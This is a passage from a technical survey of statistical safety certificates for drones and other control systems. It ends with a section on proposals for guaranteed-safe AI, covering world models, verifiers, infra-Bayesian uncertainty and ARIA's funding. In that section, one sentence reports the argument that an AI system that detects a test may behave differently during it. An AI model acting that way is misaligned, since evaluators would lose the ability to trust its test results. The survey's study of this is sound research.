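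The probability of a crash can be large even when the violation probability over states is small. If the growth condition fails in 1% of the state space, the system might enter that region early and remain there, and the gambling argument would no longer apply. Samari and colleagues point out that rare but critical violations remain possible under any guarantee of this kind.

One remedy is to require each condition to hold with a margin at the sampled states. If every state lies within ρ of a sample, and the gap between the two sides of a condition changes at a rate of at most L, then a margin of Lρ at the samples ensures the condition holds everywhere. This method needs a Lipschitz constant, L, and a dense set of samples. In a cube with sides of length 1, a spacing of 0.1 takes 100 samples in two dimensions and 100 million in eight.

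### Certificates learned from whole trajectories

Another remedy is to sample whole trajectories, so that the violation probability applies to complete runs. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026), in *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, train a neural network as the certificate. The certificate must separate the starting states from the unsafe states, and its value must not rise fast enough along a trajectory to reach the unsafe level before the deadline. Their experiments use deterministic systems with random starting states.

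Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the number of parameters does not limit how many trajectories determine the solution. The guarantee instead relies on a compression set, which is a subset of the trajectories that would produce exactly the same certificate if the algorithm trained on it alone. The algorithm builds this subset during training, adding a trajectory only if the certificate's error on it is at least as large as on those already in the subset and reducing that error would push the parameters in a conflicting direction. If errors remain at the end, the algorithm removes the subset's trajectories from the data and trains again. The removed trajectories still count towards the size of the final compression set.

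If a new trajectory violates the certificate, including it in the data would have changed the compression set. The probability of this depends on the set's size k, much as the violation probability depended on d in the scenario approach. The bound on the violation probability is never below k/N. Unlike the scenario bound, it can be computed only after training, when k is known.

Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories and a confidence of 99.999%. They compared the certificate with a direct method, which counts how many of the 1,000 trajectories violate the specification and derives a bound from that number.

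| Problem | Failure bound, certificate | Failure bound, direct | Time, certificate | Time, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two variables | 5.2% | 1.8% | 7,924 s | 7 s |
| Reach-while-avoid, two variables | 3.7% | 1.8% | 20,120 s | 7 s |
| Safety, eight variables | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Safety, two variables, some starts unsafe | 38.8% | 4.2% | 17,971 s | 3.2 s |

The third row shows that the bound need not get worse with more state variables, since an easy problem in eight dimensions can have a small compression set. But the direct method gave a better bound on every problem. A one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound would be better still, at 1.1% for no failures in 1,000 runs. In the last problem, the certificate's bound was 38.8%, while about 1.1% of new trajectories failed. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that the direct method is a valid alternative, and value the certificate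 mainly as a step towards designing controllers.

They also compared their method with an earlier one that uses a Lipschitz constant. For a model of an electric motor, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples and 307 seconds, while theirs needed 1,000 samples and 1.4 seconds. This is partly because a sample is a single transition in the earlier method and a whole trajectory in theirs. The earlier method also shows with 99% confidence that every starting state is safe, while theirs shows with the same confidence that a random starting state is safe with probability at least 99%. In a deterministic system, up to 1% of starting states could therefore fail every time.

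### Conformal prediction

The scenario approach bounds how often new cases violate a solution. Conformal prediction instead takes an existing predictor and computes how large a margin its predictions need. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, apply it to a neural network that predicts a whole trajectory from its starting state:

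1. Train the network on one set of trajectories.
2. Collect m new trajectories for calibration. Give each one a score equal to the network's largest error at any time and in any state variable. Scaling factors make errors in different quantities, such as position and speed, comparable.
3. Sort the scores and take the ℓ-th smallest, where ℓ is (m+1)(1−ε) rounded up. Call it R.
4. For a new starting state, draw a region around the predicted trajectory that allows a scaled error of up to R at every time and in every variable.

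If the new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories, the region contains all of it with probability at least 1−ε. For example, with 99 calibration trajectories and ε = 0.05, R is the 95th smallest score. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate and the dynamics are unknown, although a poor network leads to a wide region.

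To verify safety for a set of starting states, Hashemi and colleagues use a neural-network verification tool to enclose all the network's predictions, then widen the enclosure by the margins from step 4. They call the result a flowpipe. If the flowpipe does not touch the unsafe region, a new run is safe with probability at least 1−ε.

Using only the largest error requires far less data. A quadcopter with 12 state variables and 100 time steps has 1,200 predicted values. An earlier method calibrated each value separately and divided ε among them, which would take at least 24 million calibration trajectories for 99.99% coverage. With a single score per trajectory, 10,000 are enough. In the experiment, Hashemi and colleagues used 20,000, and the margin covered 99.99% of 300,000 new trajectories.

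The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new trajectories. With 99 calibration trajectories and a target of 95%, about one calibration set in 40 gives a region with coverage below 90%. Engineers can get a guarantee with a separate confidence level by choosing a higher score. For instance, the 98th smallest score gives coverage of at least 95% with 96% confidence.

With more calibration data, coverage varies less between calibration sets, but it is still an average over starting states. If 5% of runs start in a gusty corner of a building, a region with 95% coverage might miss every one of them. The scenario approach has the same limitation as conformal prediction when its cases are random runs. An interval MDP gives a separate bound for every cell, so it can show that the corner is dangerous.

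Both methods also lack a worst-case guarantee over a range of models. If the calibration trajectories come from drones of random mass, the coverage is an average over masses, which can hide poor performance by the heaviest drones.

### When the real system differs from the sampled one

Calibration trajectories often come from a simulator, whose runs do not have exactly the same distribution as the real system's. Hashemi and colleagues therefore require the guarantee to hold for every distribution within a chosen distance τ of the simulated one. These distributions again form an ambiguity set, but they describe whole runs instead of single transitions.

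In their experiments, τ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a region contains a simulated run with probability p, it contains a real run with probability at least p−τ. To guarantee 77% coverage with τ = 0.225, they calibrate the region for 99.5% coverage on the simulator.

They tested this by increasing the noise in a simulated system. The last two columns give the share of shifted runs whose errors stayed within the calibrated margin.

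| System | Allowed shift τ | Promised coverage | With adjustment | Without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Unstable oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the adjustment, the margin fell short of the target coverage in all three tests. The quadcopter's flowpipe still contained every test run, because enclosing the network's predictions had added enough slack. For the oscillator, the unadjusted flowpipe contained only 56.5% of runs.

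The adjustment helps little when the required probability is high. A guarantee of 99% is possible only if τ is below 0.01, and modest changes in a system can produce a much larger shift. In the oscillator experiment, raising the standard deviation of the noise by 38% shifted the distribution of error scores by 0.21. The distribution of whole trajectories shifts much more. If each of the two state variables receives independent noise at each of the 50 steps, and the noise can be recovered from the trajectory, the total variation distance is above 0.9.

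The guarantee requires a bound only on the shift in the scores, but engineers need runs of the real system to estimate that shift. Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 trajectories for their estimate. Engineers with that many real runs could calibrate on them directly, without adjusting for the shift.

Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, measured how much such adjustments widen the predictions. They predicted the average reward of ten simulated robots from their starting states. They compared ordinary conformal prediction, a version adjusted for shifts of 0.01 to 0.04, and a method of their own. All were meant to cover 95% of outcomes. These are the interval widths for five of the robots, in units of reward:

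| Robot | Ordinary | Shift of 0.01 | Shift of 0.04 | Imprecise networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Hopper | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Humanoid standing up | 143 | 167 | 297 | 305 |
| Swimmer | 0.0028 | 0.0030 | 0.0090 | 0.050 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.042 |

Allowing for a shift of 0.04 widened the intervals by about a third for a typical robot. The increase ranged from zero for the inverted pendulum to more than threefold for the swimmer. When the starting states came from a different distribution than the calibration data, ordinary conformal prediction fell below 95% coverage for six of the ten robots.

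The paper's own method trains three networks and uses their highest and lowest predictions as the ends of an interval, which it widens by a fixed amount. In each of 20 rounds, it finds the starting states on which the networks disagree most and collects more data there. The intervals covered at least 99% of outcomes for every robot under the shifted distribution. Compared with the intervals adjusted for a shift of 0.04, they were narrower for four robots and wider for six. For the pendulum, one of those six, they were 35 times as wide.

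Dutta and colleagues prove that their intervals have the required coverage for every distribution in a family, and they consider it an advantage that users need not know the exact shift in advance. Each distribution in the family is a mixture that gives weight 1−α to a distribution over the explored regions and weight α to any other distribution. All of them are therefore within a total variation distance of α from the original, so α limits the shift just as τ does. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a loss defined over the whole family. The networks in the experiments were trained on about 4,200 samples, and the theorem does not account for the resulting error, so the high coverage is an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

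Adaptive conformal methods, such as the one in *When World Models Lie*, do not fix the size of the shift in advance. They need feedback from the deployed system, so they cannot certify that system before its first run.

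## What the guarantees assume and what the assumptions cost

Every guarantee so far depends on something the engineers had to supply from outside the data, such as a Lipschitz constant, a range for the noise, or a belief that future runs will resemble the recorded ones. Better statistics can change which assumption the engineers make and how much data they need, but can't remove the need for an assumption.

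### Why data alone are never enough

Suppose engineers fly a drone in still air from a million starting positions, and it never hits a wall. A second drone behaves identically, except that it flies into a wall when it starts within a millimetre of one position they didn't test. Both drones would produce the same million records, so a procedure that certifies the first drone from those records would also certify the second. If the certificate covers every starting position, it is false for the second drone.

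A sound procedure therefore needs either an assumption that rules out the second drone or a weaker guarantee. A bound on the Lipschitz constant can rule it out. If the nearest tested position is 5 millimetres away and the drone there ends its step 2 metres from the wall, a drone that hits the wall in that step must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 400, which is impossible if the engineers know that the constant is below 10. The scenario approach and conformal prediction give weaker guarantees, which apply to a randomly drawn start, and they still require future starts to come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

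*Abstraction Learning with Guarantees* (Coppola, 2026) treats starting states as random because, without an assumption such as Lipschitz continuity, we can't estimate from one observed run how the result would change if the start were slightly different.

Time raises the same problem. A log of one-hour flights cannot rule out a fault that always appears after 61 minutes, and Coppola notes that only trivial bounds are possible beyond the recorded horizon without further assumptions. In one of the thesis's examples, a linear system with two state variables and three possible inputs, two million runs of four steps gave a guarantee that excluded at most 1.2% of starting states. Extending the guarantee by one step, by assuming a limit on how strongly the dynamics can squeeze states together, raised that figure to roughly 15%. Under the stronger assumption that any two states always move closer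 together when given the same input, a million runs of five steps are enough for a guarantee over any finite time that excludes at most 6.2% of starting states.

### Lipschitz constants and norms

A Lipschitz constant rules out sudden jumps in the outcome as the starting state varies. A swinging pendulum has one, but a drone that may clip a door frame does not, because two flights that start at almost the same point can end far apart. The box method also requires the same constant to hold for every noise value. If the next state is the current state multiplied by a normally distributed number, no finite constant works, because that number can be arbitrarily large.

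Data can show that a proposed Lipschitz constant is too small, but can't confirm that it is large enough. If two noise-free transitions start 1 centimetre apart and end 3 centimetres apart, the constant must be at least 3. With noise, this test fails because different gusts of wind may have caused the separation. A simulator can avoid the problem by replaying the same gust from both starting points.

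If the assumed constant is too small, the certificate can be badly wrong without any warning. Suppose a cart on a track of one-metre cells always lands in the middle of a target cell when it starts in the middle of its own. The engineers assume a constant of 0.9, so each box extends 0.45 metres in both directions and fits inside the target. After 1,000 pushes from the middle, a one-sided 95% bound puts the transition probability at 0.997 or more. But if the landing point really moves 1.5 metres for each metre of change in the start, a cart that starts within about 17 centimetres of either end of its cell always misses the target, and the true probability there is 0. More pushes from the middle would only bring the certified figure closer to 1. Pushes from random points in the cell would probably expose this error, but they would not expose a steep section that fits between the sampled points.

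Gaussian-process methods need a bound on a function norm instead. This bound has the same weakness and is harder for engineers to relate to anything they can measure.

### Independent samples

Most of these methods assume that each sample comes from a separate run. A flight log doesn't meet this condition, because each transition starts where the previous one ended.

Nazeri and Soudjani assume fully independent samples, but the box method needs less than that, because its intervals depend only on the noise during each visit to a cell. If the noise is independent from one step to the next, it is also independent across the visits in one long run. Engineers who decide in advance to use the first 1,000 visits to each cell could then keep the same confidence intervals. Coverage is a bigger problem, because an ordinary log contains no visits to most cells and especially few to dangerous ones.

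Treating dependent samples as independent makes the bounds too optimistic. Suppose engineers record 1,000 transitions of a drone without a failure, 100 on each of ten days, and the day's weather alone determines whether the drone fails. If they treat the transitions as 1,000 independent samples, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. But they have only ten independent samples, one per day, for which the bound is 26%.

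The samples also have to match the way the system will be used. In Coppola's linear example, the recorded runs used random inputs, but a controller doesn't choose its inputs at random and may pick a sequence that the sample missed. Three inputs over four steps give 81 sequences, so Coppola multiplies the original bound of 0.015% by 81 to get the 1.2%. Ten steps would give 59,049 sequences, and the same calculation would then give no guarantee. Verifying a single finished policy avoids this multiplication.

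### States that nobody can fully observe

Most methods that model individual steps assume engineers can record the whole state. This excludes systems with hidden variables, such as the temperature inside a motor or the intentions of a pedestrian. If such a variable affects the next state, the recorded state and action are not enough to determine the transition probabilities, and the estimates are averages over the variable's unrecorded values.

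Suppose a drone has a 2% chance of crashing at each step when its motor is hot and never crashes when its motor is cool. The log consists mostly of short flights, and the motor is hot in a tenth of the recorded steps. The estimated crash rate is then 0.2% per step, and the model predicts that a flight of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.82. If the motor is hot throughout the flight, the true probability is 0.13.

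Engineers can check whether states before the current one help to predict the next one. If they do, the recorded state is incomplete. Even if they don't, a hidden variable may still matter in conditions missing from the log, such as long flights in summer.

Sensor errors are easier to handle if they have a known limit. If every recorded position may be wrong by up to e, the box method stays valid when each box grows by (1 + L)e in every direction and each starting cell grows by e. Random sensor noise without such a limit is harder to handle, and Samari and colleagues list it as an open problem for systems that also have random disturbances, especially when the noise or the disturbances are correlated over time.

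Coppola's method records only labels, such as which of six stretches of road a car is on, without observing the state itself. It uses short sequences of recent labels and inputs as the states of the abstraction. For a mountain car without random disturbances, the method used a million simulated runs of 250 steps to produce a controller that reaches the hilltop within 250 steps. At 99.9% confidence, the guarantee excludes at most 2.4% of starting states. Training a policy and then verifying it, with the same total number of runs, lowered that bound to 1.4%. That policy also reached the hilltop about 39 steps sooner on average.

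### Systems that change and gusts that last

All these certificates describe the system as it was when the engineers collected the data, but propellers wear, batteries age and people change how they behave around a robot. Shift-robust methods allow for a limited amount of change, but the engineers have to choose the limit.

Monitoring can reveal a change, though often too late. Suppose a drone's collision rate per doorway rises from a known 1% to 3%. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the rise needs about 400 passages, during which the drone would collide about a dozen times. Engineers can detect a change sooner by monitoring something that changes before the collisions start, such as how far the drone drifts from its planned path.

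Abstractions also assume that the noise at one step is independent of the noise at the next, but real gusts often last longer than a tenth of a second. Suppose 1% of steps have a gust, and a drone can recover from one gusty step but not from two in a row. If the steps are independent, the probability that two given consecutive steps are both gusty is one in 10,000. If half of gusty steps are followed by another, it is one in 200.

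Unlike a Lipschitz constant, this assumption is fairly easy to test if engineers can recover the noise from the log, because lasting gusts make successive noise values similar. They can also repair the model by adding wind speed to the state, which requires a wind sensor and more cells. Factored abstractions also need the noise on different coordinates to be independent.

### The data bill

The factored benchmarks of Nazeri and Soudjani show how much data such guarantees can take. The pendulum's abstraction has 40,000 cells and three inputs. With 25,000 samples for each combination, that makes 3 billion transitions. Each lasts 0.1 seconds, so a physical pendulum would have to run for about nine and a half years. The same calculation for all five systems gives:

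| System | Cells | Inputs | Transitions | Running time | Running time with 1,000 samples per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2,601 | 21 | 1.4 billion | 43 years | 1.7 years |
| Pendulum | 40,000 | 3 | 3 billion | 9.5 years | 139 days |
| Mountain car | 250,000 | 3 | 18.8 billion | 594 years | 24 years |
| Unicycle | 125,000 | 9 | 28.1 billion | 891 years | 36 years |
| Planar robot | 810,000 | 9 | 182 billion | 5,775 years | 231 years |

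These times do not include resetting the system. The engineers would have to start the pendulum 75,000 times in each of 40,000 combinations of angle and speed. For a vehicle next to an obstacle, they would have to try each input 25,000 times, even inputs that cause a crash, unless they excluded those beforehand. With 1,000 samples per pair, the pendulum's certified probability of success was only 49%.

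Coppola concludes that the amount of data needed to replace missing knowledge grows rapidly. A little knowledge can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If the noise is added to the next state and has the same distribution everywhere, engineers can reuse the same noise samples in every cell. Nazeri and colleagues used 10,000 noise samples for a whole abstraction, though they also needed samples of the dynamics without noise. Coppola's mountain car took 250 million steps, one seventy-fifth as many as the one in the table, but it had no random disturbances and its guarantee excluded some of the starting states.

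Testing a finished policy from one starting state takes far less data than any of these and doesn't require an abstraction. The pendulum's certificate gives a success probability of at least 90.8% from one starting state, with 95% confidence. If the engineers plan 32 test runs of the finished policy from that state and all succeed, they can make the same statement without a Lipschitz constant. But the 3 billion transitions also produced the policy and a bound for every other starting cell, and the engineers can reuse the abstraction if the goal moves.

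### From the simulator to the machine

In practice, the billions of transitions come from a simulator, so the certificate covers only the simulator. A simulator can satisfy most of the assumptions by design. Its programmers can make the noise independent, its full state is available in memory, and its dynamics don't change with wear. If the code is simple enough, the programmers may even be able to calculate a Lipschitz constant from it.

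Bounding the simulator's error is one way to extend the certificate to the real system. Suppose the real system lands within a distance d of the simulated one from every state, with every input and every gust. If the engineers enlarge every box by d, the abstraction also covers the real system and the same proof applies. In the earlier cart example with boxes half a metre wide, an error of 1 centimetre would hardly matter, but an error of 25 centimetres would make every box as wide as a cell. A limit on the total variation distance would be less useful here, because that distance ignores how far the landing point moves.

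The engineers then have to justify d. They can test the physical system from a number of starting states and compare the results with the simulator's, but this measures the error only at those states, so the argument about the two drones applies again. Still, the error of a good simulator should change less from state to state than the dynamics do. Suppose the real landing point moves by up to 1 metre for each metre of change in the start, but the simulator's error changes by at most 5 centimetres. If every state is within 10 centimetres of a tested one, the landing point is uncertain by 10 centimetres without the simulator and by 5 millimetres with it. This saves a great deal of testing, but the 5 centimetres per metre is another Lipschitz constant, and the engineers can't calculate it from the simulator's code. Wind makes the comparison harder, since they can't replay a real gust in the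 simulator unless they have measured it.

Engineers can instead use the simulator only to find a policy, and derive the guarantee from tests of that policy on the physical system, so they don't need d. The guarantee covers only the starting states and conditions that the tests sampled, and an unsafe policy may destroy hardware before the engineers reject it.

### Using the structure of the system

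Knowledge of the system's structure, such as monotonicity, can replace a Lipschitz constant. A system is monotone if raising its state never lowers the next state. Samari and colleagues mention traffic networks, chemical reactions and biological systems as examples. A heated building is another. If every room starts warmer, and the heating and the weather are the same, every room will be at least as warm later.

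In a monotone system, the outcomes from the lowest and highest corners of a cell bound the outcomes from every point in between. To bound the probability that a room exceeds 25 °C in the next step, engineers can therefore sample from only the coldest and warmest corners of a cell, however many rooms there are. Most robots are not monotone, however. Nor is a pendulum, since one that starts further to the right than another may be further to the left a second later. As with a Lipschitz constant, no finite number of observations can prove monotonicity, though a single pair can refute it.

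Single-trajectory methods use the form of the equations. Suppose the engineers know that a system is linear, so the next state is Ax + Bu, but they don't know the matrices A and B. They record one run and put its states in the columns of a matrix X, its inputs in the columns of U and the next states in the columns of X⁺. Without noise,

X⁺ = AX + BU.

If the state has n variables and the input has m, and the matrix formed by stacking X on U has rank n + m, these data determine A and B exactly. The engineers don't even have to calculate them. They can pick any matrix G for which XG is the identity matrix and use the controller u = Kx with K = UG. The controlled system is then

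x⁺ = (A + BK)x = (AX + BU)Gx = X⁺Gx,

which contains only recorded data. A barrier certificate for this equation is also one for the real system.

The rank condition requires at least n + m transitions. The planar robot has four state variables and two inputs, so if it were linear and free of noise, six seconds of data could replace the 182 billion transitions.

Engineers can check the rank from the data, which they can't do for a Lipschitz constant. A log of normal operation often fails the check. If an existing controller always sets u = −0.2x in a system with one state variable, the data determine only a − 0.2b. A value of 0.1 fits both a = 0.5, b = 2 and a = 0.7, b = 3. The engineers have to vary the input independently of the state to tell these pairs apart.

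The form of the equations has to be right, and a good fit is only weak evidence that it is. The planar robot's friction reduces its speed v by 0.1 × v|v| per step. At a speed of 0.1 the reduction is 0.001, which even a small measurement error would hide, but at the top speed of 2 it is 0.4. A linear model fitted to a slow run would match the data almost perfectly and fail at high speed. Methods for polynomial systems would not solve this, because v|v| is not a polynomial.

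Noise also weakens the approach. If the noise has a known bound, the data are consistent with a set of possible matrices, which is again an ambiguity set. For random disturbances, Samari and colleagues describe a method that averages the results of many experiments with the same starting state and inputs, so a single run is no longer enough.

### Estimated constants and guarantees in the limit

Since known Lipschitz constants are hard to justify, one could estimate them instead. The obvious estimate is the steepest slope between any two samples. Without noise, this never exceeds the true constant and is usually below it, so it errs on the unsafe side. Doubling it for safety is enough only if the true constant is at most twice the estimate, which is another assumption about unsampled states.

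Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate both the transition probabilities and a Lipschitz constant from data. Their constant limits how fast the distribution of the next state changes with the current state, and they use it to decide how small the cells should be. For each input, they estimate the probability density of a next state y from a current state x as

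Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ) K(y − yᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ),

where the recorded transitions go from xᵢ to yᵢ, and K is a smooth bump that is largest at zero. Transitions that started near x therefore count most, and each spreads its weight around the point where it landed. Adding up the density over a cell gives the estimated probability of landing there.

This approach doesn't require the equations to have a particular form or the noise to be additive. The noise can even have a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so frequent that it has no mean. The noise must still be independent from step to step, and the theorems assume some smoothness.

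The main sacrifice is that the guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Zhang and Soudjani prove that the errors in both estimates shrink at the rate n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the amount of data and d is the number of state variables. An engineer with a million transitions can't calculate the size of the error from this rate. The guarantee therefore can't support a statement such as "at least 0.9 with 95% confidence", and the second drone is still possible for any finite data set.

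The error also shrinks slowly as data is added. Halving it takes 32 times as much data with two state variables and 128 times as much with four. Halving the width of an ordinary confidence interval takes only about four times as much.

The width of the bumps is also hard to choose, because the best width depends on the density that the engineers are trying to estimate. Narrow bumps give erratic estimates, while wide ones blur real differences between states.

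### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods. "Every start" means the bound holds from each starting state separately. "At a confidence level" means the bound holds with at least that probability over the random draw of the sample.

| Method | What the engineers must know or assume | Data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition counts | Finitely many states | Visits to each state-action pair | Every start, at a confidence level |
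| Box method | Lipschitz constant for all noise values | Transitions from each cell with each input | Every start, at a confidence level |
| Factored box method | The same, and independent noise on each coordinate | Transitions from each cell with each input | Every start, at a confidence level |
| Abstraction with additive noise | Noise is added to the next state; limits on the rate of change | Separate samples of the noise and the noise-free dynamics | Every start, at a confidence level |
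| Wasserstein ball | Equations of motion; range of the noise | Noise samples | Every start, at a confidence level |
| Gaussian process | Kernel, function norm and noise level | Noisy transitions | Every start, at a confidence level |
| Conformal prediction on whole runs | Future runs resemble recorded ones | Independent runs | Average over starts |
| Label sequences | Randomness only in the starting state | Runs from random starts | Most starts, up to the recorded horizon |
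| Grid of samples, system without noise | Lipschitz constant | A sample near every state | Every start, with certainty |
| Single trajectory, system without random disturbances | Form of the equations; limit on any measurement noise | One sufficiently varied run | Every start, with certainty |
| Non-parametric estimation | Smoothness | Transitions throughout the state space | Only in the limit of unlimited data |

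All the guarantees assume that the system stays the same between data collection and use. The methods that model single steps of a random system also need noise that is independent over time. Conformal prediction on whole runs doesn't need this because it treats each run as one draw, so disturbances such as gusts can be correlated over time within a run. It also doesn't require measuring the full state if the engineers can observe whether each run stays safe.

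### Whether stated assumptions help or mislead

The best argument for these guarantees is that the alternatives also rest on assumptions, usually unstated ones. A company that releases a drone after 10,000 successful test flights assumes that its customers will fly in similar conditions. A formal certificate lists its assumptions, so an aerodynamics specialist can dispute the Lipschitz constant, and onboard software can check whether successive gusts are independent. If a certified system fails more often than its bound allows, the engineers have a short list of possible reasons.

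A certificate's headline figures don't include doubt about its assumptions. A confidence level of 99.9999% allows a one in a million chance that the sample was misleading. If the engineers think there is a one in twenty chance that their Lipschitz constant is too small, that chance is 50,000 times as large. Someone who reads only that a system is "formally verified with 99.9999% confidence" will probably trust it too much.

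Published experiments provide little evidence of how often the assumptions fail on real systems such as drones, because most of the benchmarks are simulations in which the researchers chose the noise and knew the equations. These simulations confirm that the mathematics and the software work when the assumptions are true.

The risk of misleading guarantees is most serious for Lipschitz constants and function norms, because data can't confirm them and the result can depend on them sharply. For the cart that always lands in the middle of its target, an assumed constant of 0.9 gives a certified probability of 0.997. With a constant of 1.1, the boxes no longer fit inside the target cell and the certified probability is 0. Engineers could publish both figures with almost no extra work, since they can reuse the same data. Readers would then know that the certificate depends entirely on whether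 the constant is below 1, and could ask for evidence that it is.

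## Ambiguity sets in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want the makers of advanced AI systems to provide certificates that prove a bound on the probability of harm, like those control engineers compute for drones. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general framework for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can't give enough assurance for highly capable systems, because testers may miss a failure and a system that detects a test may behave differently during it. Their examples include household robots, medical advisers and DNA synthesis, so the ambiguity sets would have to cover far more than the wind and a drone's mass.

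### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. In the drone study, the world model was the equations of motion with their range of masses, the specification was the reach-while-avoid task, and the verifier was robust value iteration.

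World models are much harder to build for some applications than for others. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system translates a program from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of vulnerabilities, and the world model contains only the permitted inputs and the attacker's abilities. In another example, an AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model has to relate molecular structures to disease, and nobody has a complete model of that relationship.

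Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator learned from data is at level 1. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws, in much the same sense as the simulation relation that transfers a guarantee from grid cells to a real system. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world, which amounts to using the largest possible ambiguity set. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers separately, from 0 to 10. A verifier that produces a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9.

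Their definition also requires the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them. This means the ambiguity set must contain the truth.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail on one trip in 1,000, and a pedestrian has stepped in front of it on one recorded trip in 100. If the two events are independent, the probability of a collision is one in 100,000 per trip. But pedestrians may take more risks once they learn that these cars normally stop. If the model allows any probability from 0 to 1 that a pedestrian steps out, the upper bound on the collision probability rises to one in 1,000, but it holds however often pedestrians step out.

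Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Here the pedestrians' behaviour is uncertain in this sense, while the brakes' behaviour has a known probability. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating people in general similarly, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. The world model could instead contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check the specification for every one of them.

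Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI also call for the guarantee to reflect uncertainty about the model. In the simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps. A policy that always meets the specification in the model then does so in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is only about 0.37. Someone also still has to justify the value of ε.

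Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, funds research on this framework through its Safeguarded AI programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann calls for a modelling language that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

A convex set of probability distributions, often called a credal set, can represent both Bayesian uncertainty and ignorance of the probabilities themselves. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any distribution in the set assigns it, and its upper probability is the highest. A set with one distribution represents purely Bayesian uncertainty, and the set of all distributions represents complete ignorance. The probability intervals and Wasserstein balls used in control are also convex sets of distributions.

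### Infra-Bayesian sets

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing work on infra-Bayesianism, their extension of credal sets for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Each hypothesis is therefore a set of distributions, so it can specify the timing of traffic lights without specifying anything about how drivers behave. As in a robust MDP, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

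The main technical difference from the sets used in control concerns what happens after an observation. Suppose a warning light is on for half of a drone's flights. When it is on, the drone can take a short or a long route. The ambiguity set contains two models and all their mixtures, with these probabilities of success:

| Situation | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Light on, short route | 20% | 90% |
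| Light on, long route | 50% | 50% |
| Light off | 100% | 40% |

Before take-off, planning to take the short route whenever the light is on guarantees a success probability of 0.60, the lower of 0.60 in the first model and 0.65 in the second. Planning to take the long route instead guarantees only 0.45, so the short route is the better plan. If the light then comes on, the drone updates each model separately and again considers the worst case. The short route now guarantees 0.20 and the long route 0.50, so the drone switches to the long route. A drone that always switches in this way has an overall guarantee of only 0.45.

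Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this reversal by remembering the branch that did not happen. Each member of the set is a pair (m, b). Here m contains the probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without rescaling them to add up to 1, and b is a number that stores the contribution from the other branch. The value of a plan with payoff f is

the minimum, over all pairs (m, b) in the set, of m(f) + b,

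where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by m. When the light comes on, b is 0.5 in the first model and 0.2 in the second. The short route is then worth the lower of 0.1 + 0.5 and 0.45 + 0.2, which is 0.60, and the long route is worth 0.45. The drone keeps to its plan.

Control methods avoid the reversal by enlarging the set to make it rectangular. The enlarged set also contains a model with a 20% chance on the short route and a 40% chance when the light is off. The long route is then best both before and after the observation, with a guarantee of 0.45. Enlarging the set makes the computation easy, but the methods no longer choose the better plan.

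The higher infra-Bayesian figure is an average, like the guarantee from tossing a coin. In the first model, a drone that takes the short route with the light on succeeds only 20% of the time, so an operator who needs a guarantee for every situation would prefer the long route.

The sets are also chosen differently. A control engineer derives one set from data, with a stated confidence level. An infra-Bayesian agent starts with many hypotheses and tries to do nearly as well as if it had known from the start which of them holds. At least one hypothesis still has to be true of the world. The hypothesis that anything can happen always meets this requirement, but no guarantee follows from it.

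### What ARIA has funded

ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. The control research described above influenced the programme from the beginning, and ARIA's earlier document *Mathematics for Safe AI* cites the drone study.

ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the theory teams' task as finding new ways to represent different sources of uncertainty, so that engineers can soundly over-approximate many kinds of system. The teams include specialists in imprecise probability, the general theory of ambiguity sets. Alessandro Abate, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper and of several control papers described earlier, leads an active project on certifying AI agents. Other active projects cover stochastic modelling and supermartingale certificates, which extend the gambling argument behind barrier certificates to more complex specifications. ARIA lists Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic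 AI safety as closed.

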